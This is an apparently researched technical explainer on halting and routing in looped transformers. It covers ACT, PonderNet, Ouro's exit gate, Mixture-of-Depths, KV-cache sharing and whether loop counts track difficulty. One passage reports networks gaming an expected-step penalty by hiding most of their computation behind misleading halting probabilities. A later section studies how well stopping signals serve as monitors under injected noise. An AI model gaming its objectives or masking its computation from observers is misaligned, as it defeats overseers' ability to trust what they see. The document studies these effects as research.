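Suppose the halting values for a token are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.1, which passes the 0.99 threshold, so the token stops at step 3. The remainder is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, the three states get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the ponder cost is $3 + 0.6 = 3.6$. If one entry of the state is 2 after the first step, 4 after the second and 10 after the third, the network passes on $0.2 + 1.2 + 6 = 7.4$ for that entry. The last halting value only triggers the stop, so any value of at least 0.59 would have given the same weights, output and cost.

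### Halting at each position

In the Universal Transformer, each position has its own running total. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged until every position has halted or the model reaches its maximum number of loops. Other positions can still attend to the halted one. If the comma after "Dear Anna" halts after one loop and a later word runs for five, the word can attend to the comma on all five loops, but the comma's state doesn't change after the first.

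*Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) uses a more recent version of the algorithm as its baseline, in which positions attend to each other's running averages instead of their latest raw states. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also tried a single halting decision for the whole sequence.

Adding ACT helped the original model on some tasks. Dehghani and colleagues report that error on the bAbI story questions fell from 0.47% to 0.29%, and perplexity on LAMBADA's development set fell from 279 to 134. Translation got slightly worse. These results don't show whether the extra steps went to the harder tokens.

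### Where ACT runs into trouble

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The step count $N$ has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until the running total crosses the threshold and then changes by a whole step. Graves therefore treated $N$ as fixed and let training reduce $R$. Raising the first halting value in the example from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the ponder cost from 3.6 to 3.5, although the token still takes three steps. If training keeps raising the early halting values, the total eventually reaches the threshold in fewer steps. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) describes the ponder cost as an upper bound on the number of steps that is differentiable almost everywhere.

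The exceptions are the points where the number of steps changes. As the first halting value in the example approaches 0.69, the ponder cost falls smoothly to 3.01. At 0.69, the first two values add up to 0.99, so the token stops after two steps and the ponder cost drops abruptly to 2.31. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots such jumps, which the gradient used in training does not account for.

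For any step before the last, Graves's gradient comes to

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial \lambda_n} = g \cdot (s_n - s_N) - \tau$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the averaged state. Raising $\lambda_n$ moves weight from the last state to an earlier one, and training will do this as long as it makes the prediction worse by less than $\tau$. The comparison is always with step $N$. Since the network never computes step $N+1$, the gradient cannot show that another step would have helped. The gradient for the last halting value is zero, so a token that stops after one step provides no training signal for the halting unit at all.

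Starting training with early stops is therefore risky. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a small Universal Transformer on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with up to 18 loops. When the halting unit's bias started at zero, halting values began near 0.5 and tokens stopped after about two loops. Only four of 13 runs learned to solve more than a fifth of the puzzles, although three of the failed runs also lacked the extra memory vectors that this design proved to need. Graves had recommended a positive bias to avoid very long computations early in training, but that makes tokens stop even sooner. Sapunov instead started with a bias of −3, which gives halting values near 0.05 and lets every token run to the limit. With this bias and 8 to 32 memory vectors, all nine runs solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles.

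The time penalty is also hard to set. Sapunov found that a penalty of 0.001 from the start of training cut one run to 3.7 loops and left it solving under 4% of the puzzles. When he phased in the same penalty over the first 20,000 training steps, the average fell from about 17 loops to 11.4 with no loss of accuracy. Graves had already noted that his networks were sensitive to $\tau$ and that there was no obvious way to choose it. In his parity task, networks had to tell whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones had an odd number of ones. Networks without ACT got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less had an average error below 5%, but the number of steps they took varied a lot between runs.

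ACT's weighted average can also make a prediction hard to trace to any one step. Graves chose averaging because the alternative, stopping at random according to the halting values, makes gradients noisy. Averaging assumes that a point between two states has an intermediate meaning. Graves gave reasons to expect this roughly to hold, and noted that the weight tends to settle on a single step as training converges. When the weight stays spread over several steps, the prediction comes from a vector that isn't the state at any one step, so a researcher who applies the logit lens to each step's state may not find the answer in any of them.

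The averaging may also make training more reliable. Sapunov's ACT models scored about 57%, varying by less than a percentage point, while three models with a fixed 18 loops and no averaging scored 45%, 52% and 63%. He attributes this consistency to the averaging. That is plausible, but three runs are a small sample, and the best fixed-depth model beat every ACT model.

Graves also tried treating the halting values as real stopping probabilities and penalising the *expected* number of steps. The networks learned to avoid the penalty by setting the first halting value just below the threshold and keeping the next ones at zero until they had finished computing. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 10, the expected number of steps is about 1.2. The tenth state gets only about 2% of the weight, but the networks made that state large enough to dominate the average. An observer reading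 the halting probabilities would have concluded that nearly all the computation happened in the first step. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's baseline also combines averaged states with a penalty on expected halting time, so in principle it could avoid the penalty in the same way. They report that the weight of this penalty, too, is typically hard to tune.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit but changed the meaning of its output. In PonderNet, $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ given that the network has not stopped earlier. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is then

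$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

The same three halting values give different results under the two methods:

| Step | Halting value | Weight in ACT | Stopping probability in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| Later | – | 0 | 0.189 |

An ACT network is certain to stop by step 3. PonderNet has a 19% chance of continuing past that step, and in training it keeps computing until the stopping probabilities total more than 0.95. Training therefore provides some evidence about what happens after the point where the network would usually stop.

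The training loss is

$$L = \sum_{n} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}_n$ is the prediction at step $n$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. The first term averages the losses of the separate predictions, whereas ACT averages the states and outputs and then computes one loss. In ACT, a bad state at step 1 does no harm if later states offset it. In PonderNet, the prediction at step 1 adds its own error to the loss, with weight 0.1 in the example, whatever the later steps do. This rules out the loophole that Graves found.

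The second term replaces the ponder cost. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_n p_n \log(p_n / q_n)$, measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a reference $q$, and is zero when they match. PonderNet's reference is a geometric distribution, which results from having the same chance $\lambda_p$ of stopping at every step. With $\lambda_p = 0.3$, its first three probabilities are 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147, leaving 0.343. If a fourth and final step takes the remaining probability in both distributions, the divergence in the example is about 0.33, mostly because the network stops at step 3 three times as often as the reference. This term pushes the average number of steps towards $1/\lambda_p$, about 3.3 here. It also favours keeping some probability on every step, so that training explores different depths.

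At inference, PonderNet samples whether to stop after each step and outputs the prediction from the step where it stops. The answer therefore comes from a single state, but two runs on the same input may stop at different steps. Banino and colleagues also suggest that an attention-based network should make one stopping decision for the whole input, not one for each token.

On the parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. When both were trained on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested on lists with 49 to 96, PonderNet was almost perfect and ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet's reference distribution was easy to choose. With a setting that expected ten steps, the model still used about three, and the only setting that failed expected barely more than one. In these experiments, ACT solved the task only for a few values of $\tau$, a narrower range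 than Graves had reported. On bAbI, a transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, against 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, but the reported spreads (0.9 and 1.4) are far larger than the difference. The reduction in computation is clearer, from 10,161 steps to 1,658.

Later results are less favourable. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested a PonderNet-style rule on binary addition and found that the rule depended heavily on the order of the training data. It often collapsed to stopping at nearly the same step every time, even though the loss included a term to prevent this. A likely reason is that steps with a higher stopping probability get more weight in the loss, so they improve faster and gain still more probability. Training a similar stopping distribution by reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on unfamiliar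 problems and less variation between runs.

### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro uses the same kind of probabilities as PonderNet. After each loop, its exit gate computes $\lambda_t$ from the hidden state at that position, and the fourth and last loop gets the remaining probability. With the values from the example, the four loops get 0.1, 0.27, 0.441 and 0.189. Ouro adds up these probabilities and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold $q$, instead of drawing a loop at random. The totals here are 0.1, 0.37, 0.811 and 1, so the token exits at loop 2 if $q = 0.3$, at loop 3 if $q = 0.5$ and at loop 4 if $q = 0.9$. Users can change $q$ after training to trade accuracy for speed.

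If the training loss only averaged the prediction losses, the gate would end up always choosing the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate gives them more probability, which gives them more weight in training, which makes them better still. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a multiple of the distribution's entropy $H$ from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\, \ell_t - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t \log p_t$$

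where $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss after loop $t$. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when the gate is certain of one loop and reaches its maximum, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, when all four loops are equally likely. In the example it is 1.26. Since the divergence from a uniform distribution is $\log 4 - H(p)$, Ouro's loss amounts to PonderNet's with a uniform reference instead of a geometric one. A geometric reference favours early stopping, while a uniform one has no preference for any depth. Nothing in Ouro's loss charges for loops as such.

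But the entropy term applies to each token separately, as Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*. Suppose four tokens each need a different number of loops, and the gate puts all of each token's exit probability on the loop it needs. The average over the four tokens is uniform, but each token's own distribution has zero entropy, so the term gives it no reward. The loss therefore favours a similar, spread-out distribution for every token, however easy or hard it is. In the released Ouro models, Mishra and colleagues found that most tokens exit at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and practically none at loop 1. They propose comparing the average distribution of each training batch with the uniform one. In small models trained from scratch, this let the gate concentrate its probability on different depths for different tokens.

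Ouro's gate has a second stage of training, in which the rest of the model stays frozen. For each token, the trainers compute how much the latest loop reduced the prediction loss, counting any increase as zero. They turn this improvement $I$ into a target probability of continuing:

$$\text{target} = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, which trains the gate to continue. Since $I$ is never negative, the lowest possible target is $\sigma(-0.25) \approx 0.44$, so the formula can't produce the near-zero target that Zhu and colleagues describe as the signal to exit. A gate that matched its targets perfectly would never put the chance of exiting after a given loop above 56%, even when looping had stopped helping. An exit probability of 0.5 from such a gate is therefore a strong signal to stop.

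This second stage improved the gate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Zhu and colleagues report about 66% accuracy at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% with the original gate and 67% with all four loops.

### Stopping early without saving anything

A token that exits after loop 2 has no keys and values for loops 3 and 4, but a later token that runs for four loops needs to attend to them. Mishra and colleagues note that Ouro's published code avoids this problem by running all four loops for every token and then using the prediction from the exit the gate selects. The gate therefore saves no computation in this code.

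Models can avoid this by reusing earlier entries, as Huginn already does. Geiping and colleagues explain that a token can attend to the latest available entry of every earlier token because the same weights produced the keys and values on every loop. Mishra and colleagues applied this idea to Ouro without retraining and cut computation and cache memory by up to 30% at about the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had earlier suggested keeping only the fourth loop's entries while the model writes its answer, which barely changed scores on their two maths benchmarks. This saves memory but still requires all four loops, and Mishra and colleagues found that it reduced scores to zero on many other benchmarks.

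Early exits also complicate reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason. Zhu and colleagues report that standard software for fast text generation is designed for models in which every token follows the same path. When they generated text with all four loops but calculated the training loss as if tokens had exited early, the models didn't improve because of the mismatch. Training with a fixed four loops ran normally but didn't help either, possibly because the models were small and had already been trained extensively on worked examples.

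### The gate changes the states it judges

In both PonderNet and the first stage of Ouro's training, the gate's stopping probabilities determine when the model stops and how strongly training improves each step. If such a model performs badly, the gate may be stopping at the wrong step, or its probabilities may have caused the steps to be trained badly. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) separated these causes using small models that solved arithmetic problems in up to six loops.

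Some of the models had a learned gate, while others had none and were trained with a fixed weight on each loop's loss, such as 30% for the first loop and 21% for the second. After training, Popescu and colleagues stopped the gateless models with a confidence rule, which ends the computation when the top answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up. These models needed an average of 1.4 loops to reach 95% accuracy and about 1.6 to reach 99%. Models with comparable learned gates needed 2.8 loops or more to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

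The gates could learn when to stop, but at least in this setting, training them jointly with the model damaged the model's states. When the researchers froze a model trained without a gate and trained a new gate on its states, the gate worked well. When they did the same with a jointly trained model, the new gate did no better than the original. One jointly trained model solved only 76% of the problems even when it ran all six loops, while a model trained without a gate solved them all.

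The difference is much smaller in the large models. On six benchmarks with two Ouro models, the best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's own gate in five of twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most of the gaps were small and came from single runs. Ouro's gate is therefore about as good as a simple threshold, but it requires extra training.

### Stopping when little changes

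Huginn was not trained to halt, so Geiping and colleagues compare the model's predictions after two successive loops and stop when the KL divergence between them falls below 0.0005. If the probability of "Rome" rises from 90% to 91% and the probabilities of all other tokens fall in proportion, the divergence is about 0.0006, so the model runs another loop. If it rises only to 90.5%, the divergence is about 0.00014, and the model stops. Another rule uses the distance between successive hidden states, which takes less computation because the model doesn't have to make a prediction on every loop. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues found that this rule came within one or two percentage points of Ouro's fully trained gate at an average of two to three loops.

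Stopping rules like these need no training of their own, but whether they work depends on how the model was trained. Huginn was trained with random loop counts and Ouro with a loss after every loop, which makes their intermediate states usable. Nanbeige4.2-3B always ran two loops in training, and when Mishra and colleagues stopped it after one, its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero.

A rule that stops the model once changes become small also has to run at least one loop after the answer is ready, to confirm that little has changed. In Popescu and colleagues' timing tests on arithmetic, a confidence rule stopped after 1.26 loops on average and made the model 1.36 times as fast. A rule based on changes in the prediction needed 2.32 loops. One based on the movement of the hidden state needed 5.80 out of six, and the time spent checking made the model slower than running all six loops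 without checks.

A model's hidden state can also settle while its predictions get worse. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) measured the direction and length of the hidden state separately. In a model trained with exactly two loops, the direction converged when the model ran for more loops than in training, but the loss grew. The relative size of the updates levelled off at 12–20% while the direction kept converging, so a stopping rule based on update size would have classified the state as still moving. The paper concludes that size-based stopping is unsafe for models trained at a fixed depth, and that training with varied loop counts makes settling a usable sign that the output is stable.

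*Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter stopping rule for Sudoku. The model must run a minimum number of loops. It then stops only if its prediction has stayed the same for several loops in a row and its recent updates are small compared with the largest so far. This keeps the model from stopping during a brief pause in the middle of a computation, but it can still stop if it has settled on a wrong answer.

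### What the stopping signal tells an observer

Each of these rules produces numbers that a researcher could log for every token, and they would be useful if they showed when a model was struggling or when something had disturbed its computation. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested this by injecting noise into the Ouro models. The average exit probability hardly changed. At the fourth loop of the smaller model, the share of tokens with an exit probability above 0.5 rose from 44–47% with little or no noise to 55–72% with more, but the larger model's gate shifted in the opposite direction. With strong noise, both models became more confident than normal after every loop and settled on their top token earlier, so a confidence rule would have treated the disturbed computations as easy ones.

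| Rule | What training optimises | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Prediction loss plus $\tau(N + R)$ | The number of steps for each token and the weight of each step, though the answer comes from a blend of states |
| PonderNet | Average loss over the possible stopping steps, plus divergence from a geometric distribution | A stopping probability for each step and the single state behind the answer, though the stopping step can vary between runs |
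| Ouro's gate, first stage | Average loss over the four loops, minus $\beta$ times the entropy | An exit probability after each loop, which the loss pushes towards an even spread for every token |
| Ouro's gate, second stage | Match between the gate and the latest loop's measured improvement | An estimate of whether looping still helps, on a scale where about 0.56 is the strongest signal to exit |
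| Confidence threshold | Nothing beyond the model's ordinary training | How sure the model is after each loop, which can rise when noise disturbs the computation |
| Small change in prediction or state | Nothing beyond the model's ordinary training | How much each loop changes, which shows whether the model has settled but not whether it is right |

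## Choosing which tokens get more computation

A halting rule applies to each token separately, so the total amount of computation depends on the text. A router can instead keep the total fixed by scoring the tokens and sending only a set number of the highest-scoring ones through the next block. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which run most efficiently when the size of each batch is predictable.

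### Mixture-of-Depths

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, tried this on ordinary transformers, which have no shared block. Their router is a learned vector $w$ for each routed block. It gives the hidden state $x_i$ a score $r_i = w^\top x_i$, and the $C$ highest-scoring tokens in the sequence enter the block:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde{X}) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } C \text{ highest scores} \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

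Here $\tilde{X}$ is the set of selected states and $f_i$ is the output of the block's attention and feed-forward steps for token $i$. The selected tokens attend only to each other. Multiplying the output by $r_i$ makes the router trainable, because a small change in a score then changes the loss even if the same tokens are selected.

In the best version, every other block processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens (12.5%), and the blocks in between processed all of them. On average, a block processed about 56% of the tokens. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so the routed blocks, with an eighth of the tokens, made only a sixty-fourth of the comparisons.

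For the same training compute, the best routed models improved on ordinary ones by up to 1.5% on the training objective. A developer could also use the gain to make a model faster. One routed model with 220 million parameters ran more than 60% faster per step than the best ordinary model of that size and slightly outperformed it. Performance was far worse when Raposo and colleagues selected tokens at random, so the choice of tokens matters.

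A token that skips a block can still enter a later one, but it produces no keys or values in the block it skips, so later tokens can't attend to it there. The router's scores therefore affect later predictions as well as the current one, and a low score doesn't simply mean that the token was easy to process.

### The top tokens of an unfinished text

During training, the whole sequence is available, so the model can rank all 2,048 scores. During generation, the model produces one token at a time, so it can't determine whether the tenth token belongs in the top 256 without the scores of 2,038 tokens that don't exist yet.

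Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. The first adds a term to the training loss that pushes the sigmoid of a token's score above 0.5 if the token made the top group and below 0.5 if it didn't. During generation, a token enters the block if this value is above 0.5. The added term made the main training objective about 0.2–0.3% worse. The second solution trains a small separate network to predict from the hidden state whether the token would have made the top group. Its gradient doesn't flow back into the rest of the model, so training it doesn't affect the main objective.

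The prediction was easy, with accuracy reaching 97% early in training and 99% later. On 500 million tokens of unseen text, switching to predicted selections barely reduced performance. However, the 12.5% is then no longer a strict limit, because every token that scores above 0.5 enters the block. A passage with many such tokens takes more computation than planned.

### Early exit in ordinary transformers

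An older method saves computation by letting a token leave an ordinary stack before the last layer. CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling, 2022) did this with exit heads, which developers had to fine-tune on every layer, according to Geiping and colleagues. LayerSkip (2024) also used the lower layers to draft tokens quickly for the full model to check. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), Bae, Kim and colleagues object that early-exit methods often need a separate training phase, which can reduce quality.

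Looped transformers can draft tokens in the same way, but more simply. Geiping and colleagues point out that Huginn can draft several tokens with a few loops and then check them with more loops, continuing from the states it has already computed.

### Routing tokens to loop counts

Mixture-of-Recursions applies routing to a looped transformer with one layer before the loop and one after it. Bae and colleagues trained the router together with the rest of the model and compared two routing schemes.

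In expert-choice routing, each loop has a router that selects from the tokens that went through the previous loop. With a maximum of three loops, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds go through the second and one-third go through the third. This keeps the amount of computation constant in training but brings back the problem of ranking tokens before the text is finished. Bae and colleagues handled this problem better by adding a term to the loss than by training a separate predictor.

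In token-choice routing, the router assigns each token its full loop count before the first loop. It needs no information about later tokens, but it may give too many tokens the same loop count. Even with an extra loss term to spread tokens across loop counts, the routers often remained unbalanced for nearly half of training.

These results are for models trained with equal compute:

| Model | Parameters, excluding embeddings | Training tokens | Loss | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
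|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Two loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Up to two loops, expert-choice | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Three loops for every token | 118 million | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5% |
| Up to three loops, expert-choice | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6% |
| Up to three loops, token-choice | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.916 | 40.0% |

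Looping every token gave a higher loss than the ordinary transformer, as the scaling law for looped models would predict. Expert-choice routing with two loops gave a lower loss than the ordinary transformer, partly because it used less compute per token and could train on 35% more text. When both models trained on 20 billion tokens, its advantage in loss shrank to less than 0.01, but it used 25% less compute. Token-choice routing did worst, possibly because it has to set the loop count before the first loop's output is available.

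At the smallest size, 135 million parameters, the ordinary transformer did better than the routed models. From 360 million up to the largest size tested, 1.7 billion, the routed models matched or beat it, mostly at the lower training budgets. They are also hard to adjust after training, because the router's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving the cut-off hardly changes which tokens get through. Ouro's exit threshold, by contrast, can still be used to adjust computation after training.

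### Four tokens and seven passes

Suppose a router gives the four tokens "The", "sum", "of" and "primes" loop counts of 1, 3, 1 and 2, and the shared block has eight layers.

| | The | sum | of | primes | Passes through the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | runs | runs | runs | runs | 4 |
| Loop 2 | – | runs | – | runs | 2 |
| Loop 3 | – | runs | – | – | 1 |

The tokens make seven passes through the block instead of the 12 they would make if all of them ran three loops. This reduces the number of layer applications from 96 to 56, or by 42%. Attention computation falls by a larger share if tokens attend only to tokens on the same loop. Under the causal mask, each attention head in each layer then makes $1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10$ comparisons in the first loop, three in the second and one in the third, for a total of 14 instead of 30.

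But "primes" can't attend to "The" or "of" on its second loop, because neither has keys and values for that loop. The designer has to decide whether to accept these gaps or fill them.

### Keys and values for loops that never ran

Early-exit models also had missing entries, which CALM replaced with older ones. Looped models have more options for replacing them because their loops share weights.

Keeping a separate cache for each loop is the simplest option but takes the most memory. According to *LoopKV* (2026), Ouro-1.4B stores 768 KiB per token for its four loops. At that rate, the cache becomes larger than the model's 16-bit weights after about 3,600 tokens. Some designers replace most attention layers with linear attention, whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the text, but *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the remaining attention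 layers still need a separate cache for every loop.

Here is what each policy costs for one layer of the shared block, with up to $r$ loops per token:

| Policy | Entries per token | Entries in the four-token example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches, all tokens run every loop | $r$ | 12 | No computation saved |
| Separate caches, only for loops that ran | $(r+1)/2$ on average, if loop counts are evenly spread | 7 | Tokens that stop early are missing from later loops |
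| Copy the last state forward | $r$ | 12 | No memory saved, and copying takes time |
| One shared cache, overwritten on each loop | 1 | 4 | May need special training |
| One shared cache, first loop only | 1 | 4 | Later loops see only early states |
| $m$ slots, overwritten in rotation | $m$ | 8 if $m = 2$ | Some slots hold states from a different loop |

If the model copies the last state of "of" forward, it also stores that token's loop 1 keys and values in the slots for loops 2 and 3. "Primes" can then attend to "of" on both loops. With a single overwritten cache, each token has one slot, which holds its latest state. With $m$ rotating slots, loop $i$ uses slot $i \bmod m$, so with two slots, the third loop of "sum" overwrites its first. Huginn's cache can work this way, and Geiping and colleagues report that the model's score on mathematical word problems didn't fall when it did.

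Another option, which Bae and colleagues call recursive sharing, stores only the first loop's cache entries. With three loops, this cuts storage to a third but doesn't reduce how much data the processor reads, because every loop still reads the whole cache. Recursive sharing made expert-choice models worse but could help token-choice ones, perhaps because the extra context made up for poor routing.

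Researchers disagree about how much sharing caches between loops hurts performance. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) notes that some looped models can reuse the final loop's cache with little loss while others get significantly worse, for reasons that are poorly understood. *LoopKV* found that simply reusing the last loop's entries significantly hurt performance on several benchmarks. Training a model with sharing doesn't always solve the problem. In a September 2026 article, Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, says Nanbeige's developers halved the cache by sharing it between passes, but released the version with separate caches because it performed better. The loss can be small, however. The model in *LoopFold* (2026) computes some loop depths more than once. When trained to keep only the entries from the first computation at each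 depth, it needed five caches instead of seven, and its perplexity rose only from 7.62 to 7.68.

Overwriting the cache also creates a mismatch between training and generation. In parallel training, all tokens run loop 1 together, so "primes" can attend only to the loop 1 state of "sum". During generation, "sum" has finished its third loop before "primes" starts its first, so "primes" attends to a more developed state, and the chain of unwritten reasoning across tokens gets longer. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026), which reduces fifteen sets of cache entries to four, addresses a mismatch of this kind by adding a loss term in the last 10% of training. The term brings the two kinds of entries closer together, which removed 81–89% of the penalty the mismatch caused.

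### Why fewer operations may not save time

A server usually generates text for many conversations at once. For each step, the GPU has to load the block's weights from memory, and with a small batch this takes longer than the arithmetic. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, model the time for one loop as

$$t = \delta + \gamma N_b + \alpha N_c$$

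where $\delta$ is the time to load the weights, $N_b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $N_c$ is the number of cache entries to read, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are the times per token and per entry.

Suppose the four tokens come from four different conversations. If loading the weights takes 10 units of time and each token adds 0.1, then the three loops take $10.4 + 10.2 + 10.1 = 30.7$ units, ignoring the cache. Running all four tokens three times would take 31.2. Routing removes 42% of the passes but saves less than 2% of the time. With 4,000 tokens in the same proportions, routing would reduce the time from 1,230 units to 730, a saving of 41%.

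Standard serving software makes even the larger saving hard to achieve, because it runs the whole model as one unit, with every token following the same steps. Continuous depth batching forms a new batch after every loop and can fill empty places with tokens from other conversations. In a looped model, a token on loop 1 can share a batch with one on loop 3 because both need the same weights, whereas tokens at different layers of an ordinary transformer with early exit need different weights.

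Before a new token can fill an empty place, the token before it must pass through the closing layers and readout, and the new token must pass through the opening layers. This takes little time in Ouro, which loops its whole stack, but much more in Huginn. The GPU also sits idle after each loop while the scheduler checks which tokens have stopped and prepares the next batch. Schwethelm and colleagues avoid this wait by making each stopping decision one loop earlier, so the scheduler can prepare the next batch while the token's last loop runs. Every token must then run at least two loops, because the first decision comes after loop 1. In the example, "The" and "of" would each run one more loop, reducing the saving from five passes to three.

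At the selected exit thresholds, Ouro generated text with this system 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with all four loops, or 96–99% of the estimated maximum. Huginn was faster when the batch simply shrank, reaching 1.30 to 1.37 times its full-depth speed. These tests replayed recorded exit decisions and measured only speed. Schwethelm and colleagues caution that stopping more tokens early can reduce accuracy.

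Processing the prompt limits the gain further, since their method saves loops only while the model writes. If the four-token example were typical, writing could be at most $12/7 \approx 1.71$ times as fast. Prompts took between 3.7% and 36% of GPU time in their tests, and at 36% the overall speedup would be

$$\frac{1}{0.36 + 0.64/1.71} \approx 1.36$$

Bae and colleagues had reported a larger gain for Mixture-of-Recursions, which ran up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary transformer but with slightly lower quality. However, their test had no prompts, and Schwethelm and colleagues note that it also left out scheduling and cache updates.

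Du, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, save loops on the prompt instead. The GPU processes prompt tokens in large parallel batches, so removing work there saves time more reliably. They ran Huginn for 16 loops on most of the prompt but for 32 on its last token and on every token of the answer. On questions with long prompts and very short answers, the model handled 1.87 times as many requests as with 32 loops throughout, and its accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points. But running 20 loops on every token gave almost the same accuracy, and the 16/32 split was only 19% faster. For a looped version of the open model OLMo-2, the fastest setting that met their accuracy requirement was four loops for every token.

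## Does computation time follow difficulty?

When tokens stop after different numbers of loops, anyone running the model can print each token's loop count next to the word. A token may run for many loops because it belongs to a harder part of the problem, but also because its prediction is uncertain, its hidden state settles slowly, or training penalized extra loops only lightly. The count alone doesn't distinguish these causes. If harder parts of a problem got more loops, the counts would show where the model does most of its reasoning, with much less work than training a probe or patching activations.

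### Early maps of ponder time

When Graves introduced ACT, he trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time and measured their ponder time, the number of steps they took on each character. ACT didn't improve the predictions much, but the networks took more steps at transitions that are hard to predict, such as spaces between words and the ends of sentences. Graves suggested that ponder time could be used more generally to find boundaries between segments in a sequence.

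Once a network has read "Colosse", the next letter is nearly certain, but after a space the next word could start with almost any letter. The extra steps at the space may help the network work out the next word, or they may only reflect its uncertainty.

Dehghani and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty with the bAbI story questions, because each kind of question needs a known number of supporting facts. For example, "Where is the ball?" needs two facts if John picked up the ball and then went to the garden. The average ponder time was 2.3 steps for questions that need one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. Each position in this model held a whole sentence, so the map showed which sentences got the most computation. In three-fact stories, many positions stopped after one or two steps and only a few continued. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to ignore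 irrelevant sentences.

However, the three-fact stories were also much longer and contained more irrelevant sentences, so the number of facts was not the only thing that changed. Step counts in these stories varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 steps. The trend is real, but we can't tell from these averages whether a sentence with six steps was part of a longer chain of reasoning.

### Problems with a known number of steps

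A better test needs problems whose required depth the researcher can set. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* uses graph reachability, the task of determining whether a path leads from one node of a network to another. Each node can attend only to its neighbours, so information travels at most one link per loop. The paper's main model runs for an externally set number of loops. It solved problems with paths of up to eight links when it had at least one loop per link, but its accuracy dropped to chance with one loop fewer.

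The paper also trained a Universal Transformer with ACT, of about the same size, on paths of one to five links. Its ponder count at the start and end nodes was about 3 for one-link paths and only about 4.5 for paths of eight to twelve links. It still solved at least 96% of the six-link problems, but from eight links on its accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing. The count rose with difficulty, but it was too high for the easiest problems and apparently too low for the hardest. A count of 4.5 did not distinguish an eight-link problem from a twelve-link one, or reveal that the model was guessing at both.

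The ponder penalty probably contributed to this. Training also included no problems that needed more than five links, so the halting unit may not have learned when to continue.

These counts cover only two nodes. According to the paper, a node stops updating when it halts, but nodes still running can keep passing information. That may be how the model solved six-link problems with a count of about 4.3. The same caution applies to any looped transformer with attention, because a token's loop count leaves out computation at other positions that the token later attends to.

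Popescu and colleagues found a closer match between stopping time and difficulty on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The model received no explicit information about an expression's length, but the learned gates put more exit probability on later loops when an expression had more operations. When Popescu and colleagues forced the models to answer after each loop, the answers at those later loops could still be wrong, so a late exit suggested a long expression but didn't show that the model was solving it.

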